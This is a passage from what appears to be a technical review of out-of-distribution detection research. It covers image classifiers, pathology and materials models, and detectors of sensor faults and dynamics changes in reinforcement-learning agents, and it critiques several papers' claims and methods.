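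These images are much harder to detect. The best combination of eight supervised networks and 21 scores missed 64.4% of them. But the dataset may overstate how hard detection is in ordinary use, because it consists of images that people had already mistaken for an ImageNet class. Some of the training photographs are probably mislabeled in the same way, which would have taught the classifier to call such a fish an electric ray.

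On the same images, the performance of negative labels depended heavily on the choice of words. With 5,000 dictionary words chosen to be far from ImageNet's classes, NegLabel's average miss rate over eight image-and-text models was 74.6%. The miss rate fell to 58.6% when Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked a language model for 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it was 13.8%. The image encoders could therefore separate most of the images, but only when given the names of the unfamiliar objects.

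### Detectors that learn to recognise a test set

A detector can also do well by recognising which dataset the test images came from. Suppose a researcher trains a detector on half of the Textures images and tests it on the other half. A good score shows that the detector isn't relying on memorised images, but it may have learned what Textures photographs look like rather than how to recognise unfamiliar objects.

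Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the difference. They trained a linear classifier on a network's features to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In one test, the unfamiliar training images included half of the dataset used for testing. In the other, they came only from different datasets. For comparison, they used a score with no settings to tune:

$$s(x) = \log\min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x),$$

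where $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the normalised features to the mean of class $c$. These are the average AUROCs over 11 ImageNet networks and six types of CIFAR-100 network:

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, trained on half of the test dataset | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Linear classifier, trained on other datasets | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| Score without tuning | 0.891 | 0.808 |

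On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the apparent gain over the untuned score disappeared when the whole test dataset was new. On CIFAR-100, the trained detector did worse than the untuned score under the same condition. A neural network with many more parameters but only 13 summary measurements as input lost less than the linear classifier did, so the detector's size doesn't explain the loss. The loss depends more on whether the detector's inputs reveal which familiar class an image resembles. If most images in one test set resemble the same few classes, a detector can learn that pattern, but images in the next dataset will resemble other classes.

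Choosing a single constant on separate tuning images, as in OpenOOD, did not measurably inflate scores on either benchmark. Lee and Kang's results are a reason for caution mainly with detectors that learn many parameters from examples of unfamiliar data.

### Cancer slides and materials

Doctors diagnose lung cancer partly by examining slides of tissue, and classifiers can help distinguish two common subtypes, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If someone submits a slide of non-cancerous tissue by mistake, an ordinary classifier will still label it as one of the two. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUECAM, a system designed to prevent this.

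TRUECAM trains the network to roughly preserve distances between inputs and to be less certain about inputs far from its training data. It divides each slide into small tiles and discards those that don't clearly indicate one of the two subtypes. Conformal calibration then produces a set of possible subtypes that should include the correct one for, say, 95% of patients. If the set contains both subtypes, a pathologist decides.

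The 95% guarantee fails when slides fall outside the model's scope. In a test with equal numbers of valid and out-of-scope slides, the set of possible subtypes contained the correct answer only 47.7% of the time, because half of the slides belonged to neither of the two subtypes. Removing the slides that the detector flagged raised this to 93.1%. But to catch 98% of the out-of-scope slides, the detector also had to reject 13.1% of the valid ones, which would add to the pathologists' work. TRUECAM can also enlarge these sets to allow for out-of-scope slides that the detector misses.

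The best anomaly score again depended on the network. With an older image network, one minus the tiles' average maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.910 for a score based on the model's uncertainty. With CONCH, a network pretrained on pathology images, the softmax score's AUROC fell to 0.854 and the uncertainty score's rose to 0.993. The developers haven't yet tested how pathologists would use or override TRUECAM in a working clinic.

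Detectors designed for photographs transferred poorly to materials science. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 post-hoc scores on networks that predict material properties from atomic structure. The unfamiliar materials differed from the training data in composition or structure. All 15 scores had an AUROC of around 0.5, no better than chance.

To find out why, they trained separate classifiers on the networks' features, using labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar materials. In some cases these classifiers could tell the two apart, so the features contained information that the post-hoc scores had not captured. In other cases even the trained classifiers failed, so a better score computed from the same features would probably not have helped.

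## The 2025 experiments on whether a classifier can recognise unfamiliar inputs at all

Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs receives a photograph of an aeroplane. A feature score measures how far the aeroplane's features lie from those of the training photographs, and a logit score measures how unsure the network is between "cat" and "dog". Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures whether the photograph came from a different distribution, so inventing better scores won't solve the problem. The network learned only what separates cats from dogs, and judged on that alone, an aeroplane may look like a typical dog.

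The ICML position paper *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025) and a longer version that also covers generative models both argue that supervised classifiers are poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, and that the resulting errors are irreducible. The experiments support the general criticism better than the claim that the errors are irreducible.

### Overlapping features and irrelevant ones

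In the simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 95% of new images from those classes. They then tested it on images of dogs, which it had not been trained to distinguish from cats. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

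Training on three classes doesn't require a network to learn much about animals, so the 2025 experiments also included four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each network, a linear classifier called an "oracle" learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the last-layer features. The oracle was trained on labelled examples of both groups, which a real detector doesn't have, but it still made errors on held-out images from difficult test sets such as ImageNet-OOD.

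Li and colleagues use the oracle to divide up the error of the Mahalanobis score. If $A$ stands for AUROC, then

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = (1 - A_{\text{oracle}}) + (A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}}) + (A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}}).$$

They call the first term irreducible. The last term measures the harm from irrelevant features, where $A_{\text{selected}}$ is the AUROC of the same score with only the most useful directions. To find those directions, they ran PCA on features from familiar and unfamiliar inputs together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

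Irrelevant features can hide a useful one, as irrelevant columns did in the tables. If unfamiliar images differ by five standard deviations in one of 768 independent features, the AUROC of the squared distance is about 0.67. With only 32 features, including the one that differs, it is about 0.96. A detector that used only that feature and took the direction of the shift into account would exceed 0.999.

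But the useful directions depend on the unfamiliar data. With one of the transformers, the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on Textures and iNaturalist. ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, are meant to discount irrelevant directions using familiar data alone. On the transformers, they helped very little or made results worse.

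### Uncertainty about the label

Logit scores inherit these problems, because the network computes its logits from the same features. They also have a separate problem, because an image can have an uncertain label without being unfamiliar, or be unfamiliar without having an uncertain label.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these images, which come from the training distribution. The networks were much less certain about them than about other images from that distribution, and logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

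*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found a related overlap in classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Low-confidence mistakes made up 93.2% of the misclassified familiar images, and their energy scores tended to fall in the same range as those of unfamiliar images.

A network can also be confident about something it has never seen. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks. An ImageNet ResNet-50 was similarly confident about the "striped" images in Textures, and every logit score the researchers tried was about as bad as guessing at identifying them as unfamiliar.

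Across 14 networks and three test sets, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the other logit scores also averaged over 60%. Results varied by test set and network. On Textures, the largest logit missed 49% of the images on average. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP missed 83.2% with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained without labels on a huge image collection). The best available detectors now do better than these averages. EVA02-L misses only 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD, though its pretraining may have helped.

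Li and colleagues found the same problem in language. They tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Multi-NLI, four logit scores accepted 95% to 96% of SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which is no better than chance. For QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles, they report 83% to 88% in their table but 92% in their text.

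The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the shift is mostly in the style and subject of the sentences. If BART still classifies them correctly, a user would arguably want them accepted.

### The price of outlier exposure, and other remedies

Li and colleagues measured the effects of outlier exposure by training two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and the other also to be uncertain about outliers from the TIN-597 dataset. The second model was better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

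The next test measured how well both networks classified familiar objects under covariate shift, using two other photograph collections with largely the same classes and a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and similar damage. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10%, and accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell. A likely reason is that a blurry truck looks a little like the outliers, so the network has learned to make less confident predictions about it. The experiment covers one small network and one outlier set, so the size of the loss may not carry over to larger models. Still, a user who needs the classifier to work in fog should check for a similar loss.

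A more direct approach adds an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which also belonged there but are closer to porcupines than to cups.

I would not call this the wrong question, exactly.

 An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of familiar images and outliers would output

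$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the two densities. This is the probability that $x$ is familiar rather than an outlier, which is close to what Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that many methods that train on stand-in OOD data estimate combinations of the same few core quantities. Their weakness is that $p_{\text{out}}$ describes cups and skyscrapers, and the next unfamiliar input may be a hamster.

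Combining scores didn't help reliably either. Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP improved detection on Textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Bayesian methods and ensembles measure a different kind of uncertainty, which is about which network is right given limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although the number of unfamiliar objects in the world does not. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer on top of ResNet-18 features, trained to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of an ordinary single network.

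The argument assumes that the data eventually settle every parameter. In a simple Bayesian linear model, the uncertainty about an input one unit along some direction is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda + n v},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior, $n$ is the number of training examples and $v$ is how much they vary in that direction. With $\lambda = 1$ and $v = 1$, the uncertainty falls from about 0.01 at 100 examples to 0.0001 at 10,000. If the training data never vary in that direction, $v$ is 0 and the uncertainty stays at 1 forever. A Bayesian detector can therefore keep flagging inputs with entirely new features, but not new combinations of old ones.

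### How irreducible is the error?

The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can miss differences that other methods detect easily. Suppose two familiar classes have features near −3 and 3, and unfamiliar images have features near 0. No single threshold separates the middle from both ends, so a linear oracle has an AUROC of about 0.5, while the distance to the nearest class mean separates the groups perfectly. The oracle is used to divide up the error of the Mahalanobis score, but that score is also nonlinear, so the oracle isn't strictly an upper limit on its performance. A linear classifier is much more capable with hundreds of features than in this example, but a nonlinear one might still remove some of the remaining error.

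The oracle's results can also be too optimistic. Li and colleagues trained and tested it on images from the same unfamiliar dataset, and Lee and Kang's experiments showed that a classifier trained this way partly learns to recognise the dataset. Some of the oracle's advantage over real detectors may therefore come from recognising photographic style rather than novelty that the detectors missed.

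The restriction to the last layer also matters. Each layer computes its output from earlier ones, so the last layer can't contain more information about the image than the pixels do, and it may contain much less. Late in training, classifiers tend towards neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) explains that the class means then form a regular shape with one dimension fewer than the number of classes. For aeroplanes, cats and trucks, that shape is a flat triangle, and the features of a dog image have to lie somewhere in its plane.

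Two other papers fit this account. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that detection suffers when a training penalty pulls each class's features together, and that Mahalanobis distances on features from several scales work better. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) compares each image with class averages from several layers to use differences still present before the collapse.

In October 2025, Meza De la Jara and colleagues ran the broadest test of earlier layers. They applied each network's own final step to its intermediate layers and computed the usual confidence scores. A single earlier layer rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers helped CLIP the most, but hardly changed the results for supervised vision transformers, the kind of network at issue here.

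This doesn't show how much information the earlier layers contain. Training never adapted the final step to their outputs, and in supervised networks it gave nearly equal probabilities to every class until the layers near the end. A nonlinear classifier trained on each layer would be a fairer test. Neither group ran one, so these experiments don't show how much of the "irreducible" error would remain.

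Even if a network's features contain the information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a detector has to find it without examples of unfamiliar data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) compared such detectors with a linear classifier trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar examples, using four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and 24 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on every pair. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, it reached 0.953, while the better of the Mahalanobis and kNN detectors reached 0.635 on the same features.

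Balachandran also proved that when unfamiliar data differ from familiar data by a shift in the mean, the AUROC of a simple Mahalanobis detector depends on the size of the shift relative to the spread of the familiar data, not on its direction. A detector trained only on familiar data cannot learn in which direction unfamiliar data will differ. This supports Li and colleagues' point about irrelevant features more than their point about missing ones. On these small benchmarks, the features contained most of the information a detector needed.

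### Broad pretraining

Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, because a network trained on more kinds of object learns more kinds of feature. In a comparison of 54 networks, MSP detected ImageNet-OOD better as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 75%. Beyond that, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, outperformed others with nearly the same accuracy.

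Scale alone reduced the error slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the linear oracle had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six detection scores did worse than the oracle at every size. Selecting better directions would have closed much of that gap.

A detector can use features from a network other than the classifier, which weakens the objection that the classifier never learned the right ones. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, used a separate network to measure how far new images were from ImageNet's training images, and rejected the most distant ones. They scored the resulting gain in the classifier's accuracy from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible). For one transformer, the gain was 0.449 with DINOv2 features and 0.194 with features from MobileNet-V2, a small network trained on ImageNet labels. An older DINO network,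 trained only on ImageNet and without labels, reached 0.414. Learning without labels may therefore account for more of the benefit than DINOv2's extra training data, although MobileNet-V2 is also a much smaller network. The test images all belonged to ImageNet classes, so the result concerns mistakes under covariate shift and provides little evidence about detecting new kinds of object.

Later papers that discuss Li and colleagues' argument mostly accept it. Balachandran says the two sets of findings reinforce each other. The position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites them as evidence that detection methods conflate different kinds of shift. Another position paper is titled *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*.

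### When detection is learnable

Li and colleagues say that detection isn't inherently difficult, and recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But that probability depends on what the other distribution is and how often inputs come from it, neither of which is in the training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what any method could achieve without this information. They called detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest possible error for every allowed pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions as its training set grows.

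If every pair is allowed, no algorithm can do this. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), attributes the failure to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unfamiliar ones from 1 to 3. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts everything from 1 to 2 and is wrong 5% of the time, while rejecting that range would be wrong 45% of the time. If 90% are unfamiliar, the error rates are reversed and rejecting that range is better. The training data look the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to determine which rule is better.

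Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that every learnable problem must satisfy:

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs, $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, $R^\alpha$ is their weighted average, and $\inf_h$ is the lowest value that any available rule $h$ can reach. In the example with 10% unfamiliar inputs, the left side is 0.05. The right side is 0, because accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and rejecting everything makes none on unfamiliar ones.

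Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For example, familiar readings might take any value between 0 and 1, or only a trillion particular values in that range, with unfamiliar readings in the gaps. A thousand training readings would look much the same either way, but a new reading between two of them would be normal in the first case and almost certainly unfamiliar in the second. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is impossible without overlap for detectors of limited flexibility, which include ordinary neural networks of a fixed size.

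Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended this to detectors of any flexibility, and disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues in the process. They also relaxed the goal. Uniform learnability requires a sample size, fixed in advance, that works for every allowed pair. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm keep collecting data for as long as the particular distribution requires. These are their results when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap:

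| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width between the two | Yes | Yes, if familiar data lie within a known range |
| One of the two has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if familiar data lie within a known range |
| Familiar data fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
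| Convex region, and familiar data have a density | Yes | No |

The simplest algorithm relies on a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the two are always more than a distance $\tau$ apart, the detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training point. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training points cover more of the familiar region. This is nearly a kNN detector, and Fang and colleagues note that kNN approaches the lowest possible error for far-OOD data in a bounded space. If the familiar inputs form a convex region, the detector can accept everything that lies between training points.

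Fang and colleagues found other conditions that restore learnability. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network can succeed with MSP, ODIN or energy as its score. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-10 images, so the theorem doesn't help in deciding how many training photographs to collect. Another condition is that the familiar and unfamiliar data together cover the whole input space, their density is nowhere too high or too low, and some available rule separates them without error. Everything outside the familiar region is then unfamiliar, so learning that region is enough.

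The gap condition also becomes impractical in many dimensions. If familiar features span ten times the width of the gap in each direction, covering that space takes at least $10^{2048}$ cells for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties. It is not yet known which properties these are or whether near-OOD images have them. Fang and colleagues warn that familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap in some near-OOD problems, in which case their impossibility results would apply.

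## Reinforcement-learning agents in simulators whose physics or sensors change

CartPole is a simulated task in which a program must balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. At each step the program receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. It earns one point per step until the pole falls, the cart leaves its track or the episode reaches its maximum length, often 500 steps.

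Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- the set of states $S$, here all combinations of the four numbers
- the set of actions $A$, here a push to the left or to the right
- the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$
- the reward function $R(s, a)$, here one point per step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ chooses the actions, and the program that follows it is called an agent. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward,

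$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. If the pole becomes heavier after training, or a sensor fails, the policy still outputs a push at every step, just as a classifier still names a class for an unfamiliar photograph.

### Sensor faults and changed dynamics

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of change. A sensor fault alters what the agent observes and leaves the physics alone, as when dust settles on a camera lens. A dynamics change alters the transition function, for example through stronger gravity or a motor that delivers half its usual force. (They call dynamics changes "semantic", by analogy with image classification, although an agent's observations have no class labels.)

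Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scheme in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They list five things that can change: the starting state, the observations, how a device carries out the policy, the dynamics and the reward. Rounding a network's weights to fit a cheaper chip is an example of the third. Each change can happen between training and use, during use, or both. The scheme helps prevent overly broad claims, because a method that works with new camera angles may not work with a worn motor. None of the published studies they selected tested changes in the observations or in how a device carries out the policy.

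### Feedback and autocorrelation

An agent's next observation depends partly on its last action, whereas an image detector has no effect on the photographs it receives. This feedback can hide a change. Suppose a steady wind tilts CartPole's pole to the right. The policy pushes the cart to the right more often, which keeps the pole's angle within its usual range. Each state looks ordinary, and only the relation between pushes and movements has changed. Feedback can also amplify a small fault. If the position sensor reads slightly low, the policy may steer the cart towards the end of the track, where the readings are unfamiliar.

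Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which the observations alone contain no evidence of a change. An agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera now mirrors the image, so it still shows "left" 70% of the time. The change can become detectable once the agent moves and the picture moves in the wrong direction.

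Some changes stay hidden unless the agent does something that they affect. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that acts to test its surroundings. Suppose a robot that trained on blocks of many weights fails to lift a new one. The block may be heavy, or a motor may be broken. The method finds the training environments that most resemble the new environment, here those with heavy blocks. It then searches for a sequence of actions whose results separate these environments and the new one into two groups as cleanly as possible. If the new environment ends up in a group of its own, the method flags it as out-of-distribution.

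In a simulator with a three-fingered robot hand, this method produced no false alarms and always detected a change in how often the robot's sensors updated. One simulated walker learned to let itself fall, which reveals the strength of gravity whatever the walker weighs. Small changes were harder to detect, and results were poor when a robot's mass was 20% above or below normal. Experiments that involve falling also need a setting where a fall is harmless.

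Successive observations are also autocorrelated, meaning each resembles the one before. For example, a pole that leans three degrees at one step will still lean about three degrees at the next. Nasvytis and colleagues tested the detectors of Chan and of Chen and colleagues, which look for changes in the average readings of many sensors, on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. The AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.53 because both detectors usually raised an alarm within the first few steps of an episode. They probably did so because a moving arm's average readings change constantly in normal operation.

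### Uncertainty about the value of actions

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, 2019) introduced the first practical detector for such agents. It works with deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The anomaly score is the network's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. It excludes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the task and can't be reduced with more data.

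As with image classifiers, disagreement within an ensemble is one way to measure epistemic uncertainty. If three networks estimate the value of a push to the left at 10, 60 and 35 points, the state is probably unfamiliar. But this method scores each state separately, so it can miss the wind in the example above, where each state remains familiar.

### Prediction errors

A model that predicts the next observation can catch a change in how states follow one another. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which has a memory of earlier observations and outputs random samples of what might come next. To look several steps ahead, the method feeds each predicted observation back in as if it had really occurred. The anomaly score is the average distance between the actual observation $o_t$ and the predictions for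 that moment:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert o_t - \hat o_t^{(i)} \rVert_1.$$

They used five networks with eight samples each, so $n = 40$.

The tests covered seven simulated tasks, including CartPole. They used four sensor faults (random noise, a dead sensor, a wrong scale and a slow drift) and four dynamics changes (wind from either side, altered gravity, and altered weights, lengths or motor power). They excluded changes that made the agent fall over at once, since those are trivial to detect. In CartPole, the average reward fell from 500 to between 405 and 448.

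Predicting further ahead helped detect the slow sensor drift, which is too small to notice after one step but adds up over 10 or 20. For most other sensor faults, one-step predictions worked best. With one-step predictions, RIQN's AUROC in CartPole was 0.979 for sensor faults and 0.839 for dynamics changes. Removing the memory lowered the average AUROC from 0.890 to 0.783 in Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

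The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Tom Haider and colleagues published in 2023, predicts only one step ahead but also uses the agent's action. Each network in the ensemble outputs a bell curve for the next state, and the method draws samples from all of them. The score is the squared distance from the real next state to the closest sample:

$$A_t = \min_i \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(i)} \rVert^2.$$

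Suppose the samples for the cart's speed after a push are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21. If the real speed is 0.20, the score is 0. If the cart has become heavier and reaches only 0.12, the score is 0.0049. Because the score is a minimum over the samples, an outcome close to any one of them doesn't count as strange.

### Features of the last ten readings

Nasvytis and colleagues argued that detectors based on one-step prediction errors miss faults that are small at each step but related over time. Their detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten observations and ignores the agent's actions. For each sensor, it computes 794 standard statistics of the ten values, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. An isolation forest trained on normal episodes turns these statistics into a score. Each sensor has its own forest, so DEXTER uses four for CartPole and averages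 their scores.

To test this idea, they added random noise to the simulators and trained a policy with it, so that the noise itself was familiar. Partway through each test episode they changed only the correlation. The noise had been independent from step to step, $Y_t = \varepsilon_t$, and now followed

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

so that a high value tended to follow a high value. In a second version each value depended on the one two steps earlier. The size of the noise stayed the same.

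The simplest test used a stream of noise with no physics. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 for one-step correlation and 0.83 for two-step correlation, while PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50. PEDM's failure is expected, because a one-step model trained on independent noise can only learn the average and spread of the next value. Correlated noise has the same average and spread, so the prediction errors don't grow.

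DEXTER also had the best AUROC in 17 of 18 settings with noise in the observations and 11 of 12 with noise in the physical state. Both exceptions were in Reacher. With light noise on the arm's sensors and one-step correlation, PEDM scored 0.81 and DEXTER 0.67.

The ranking reversed for large changes in the physics. The following results are for severe changes in CartPole. The delays were measured with a cumulative-sum test added to each detector, and a delay of 200 steps means the detector raised no alarm before the episode ended.

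| Change | PEDM, AUROC | DEXTER, AUROC | PEDM, delay | DEXTER, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes multiplied by a constant | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.7 | 50.4 |
| Random noise in the pushes | 0.98 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 69.4 |
| Constant added to the pushes | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Different body mass | 0.90 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 50.9 |
| Extra outside force | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 200.0 |

For minor versions of the same changes, DEXTER scored between 0.72 and 0.76, while PEDM scored below 0.70 on four of the five. Oddly, DEXTER did worse on every severe change than on its minor version. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to DEXTER's need for a longer stretch of data. A severe change may topple the pole before ten new readings arrive. The researchers suggest combining the two detectors, which seems sensible because their strengths overlap little.

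### CUSUM on detector scores

To turn scores into alarms, Nasvytis and colleagues added the cumulative-sum test to DEXTER and called the result DEXTER+C. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some normal episodes and compute the average DEXTER score $\bar A$ on half of them.
2. In each episode of the other half, add up $A_t - \bar A$ step by step, and record the highest total.
3. Choose a threshold $\tau$ that 1% of these highest totals exceed.
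4. In use, compute $S_t = \max(0,\, S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A)$ and raise an alarm when $S_t > \tau$.

As printed, the algorithm has two flaws. The total in step 2 can become negative, but the total in step 4 can't. If the first four values of $A_t - \bar A$ are −2, 1, 1 and 1, the step 2 total goes −2, −1, 0, 1 and peaks at 1, while the step 4 total goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and peaks at 3. A threshold based on the step 2 totals is therefore too low for the step 4 totals. If the scores are independent and the episodes long, about 2% of normal episodes will give a false alarm instead of the intended 1%.

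The more serious flaw is that DEXTER+C subtracts only the normal mean. In Page's original test, normal readings lower the sum on average, which keeps pulling it back to zero. DEXTER+C's sum has no such downward trend, so it tends to climb higher the longer an episode lasts. Under the same assumptions, normal episodes twice as long as those used to set the threshold would give a false alarm about 14% of the time, and episodes four times as long about 40% of the time.

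The usual remedy is to subtract a small extra amount, known as slack or drift, at every step. Danesh and Fern had already done this in 2021. Nasvytis and colleagues describe CUSUM as optimal, but the proofs require log-likelihood ratios, which isolation-forest scores are not. DEXTER's scores also aren't independent, since successive windows of ten readings share nine.

For minor changes, DEXTER+C's average delay was between 42 and 54 steps across two tasks and five kinds of change. The delays could be this similar because minor changes all affect the scores about equally, or because the sum keeps growing even when nothing has changed. False-alarm rates could show which explanation is right, but the results tables don't include them.

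PEDM with the same test was instead slow to raise alarms on Reacher. Its AUROC was at least 0.95 for four of the five severe changes, but for three of those four the alarm came after more than 190 steps on average, in episodes of about 200 steps. The scores ranked the steps well, but their sum rarely reached the threshold.

Even with slack, Danesh and Fern's methods flagged about 10% of normal steps, which they consider far too many for practical use. Frequent false alarms also make short delays easy to achieve. In CartPole, RIQN flagged 17% of normal steps and had a delay of 5.1 steps for sensor faults. An alarm that went off at random on 17% of steps would have an average delay of five or six steps.

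### DEEDEE's two features

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other measures how similar the newest reading $x_{10}$ is to the nine before it:

$$k = c\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right).$$

The method is otherwise the same as DEXTER. An isolation forest doesn't depend on a column's units, so the constant $c$ makes no difference and only $\sigma$ needs tuning.

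Aljaafari and colleagues wonder why this works for correlated noise when neither feature measures correlation. The reason may be that correlation makes unusually high or low means much more common. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten values has a standard deviation of 0.32, because high and low values mostly cancel. If each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, they rarely cancel, and the mean's standard deviation rises to 0.92. The mean alone had an AUROC of at least 0.80 in every CartPole test with correlated sensor noise.

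DEEDEE took about two seconds to train on 45 episodes, compared with 20 minutes for its predecessor, DEXTER, which roughly matches the claimed 600-fold saving. PEDM took four minutes, so the saving over PEDM is closer to 110-fold.

In the 12 tests with correlated sensor noise, the tables show that DEEDEE beat PEDM in 11 and beat DEXTER in six, with one tie. Aljaafari and colleagues claim 12 wins over PEDM and seven over DEXTER. PEDM won the test with strong one-step noise on Reacher, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.82. The claimed average gain over DEXTER of about five points is correct for these tests, and the gain was larger when the noise affected the physical state, with an average AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.70.

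The claim that DEEDEE matches or surpasses existing detectors across standard tests is harder to defend. For severe dynamics changes on Reacher, PEDM won four of five comparisons by wide margins:

| Severe change on Reacher | PEDM | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|
| Action multiplied by a constant | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Random noise in the action | 0.99 | 0.65 |
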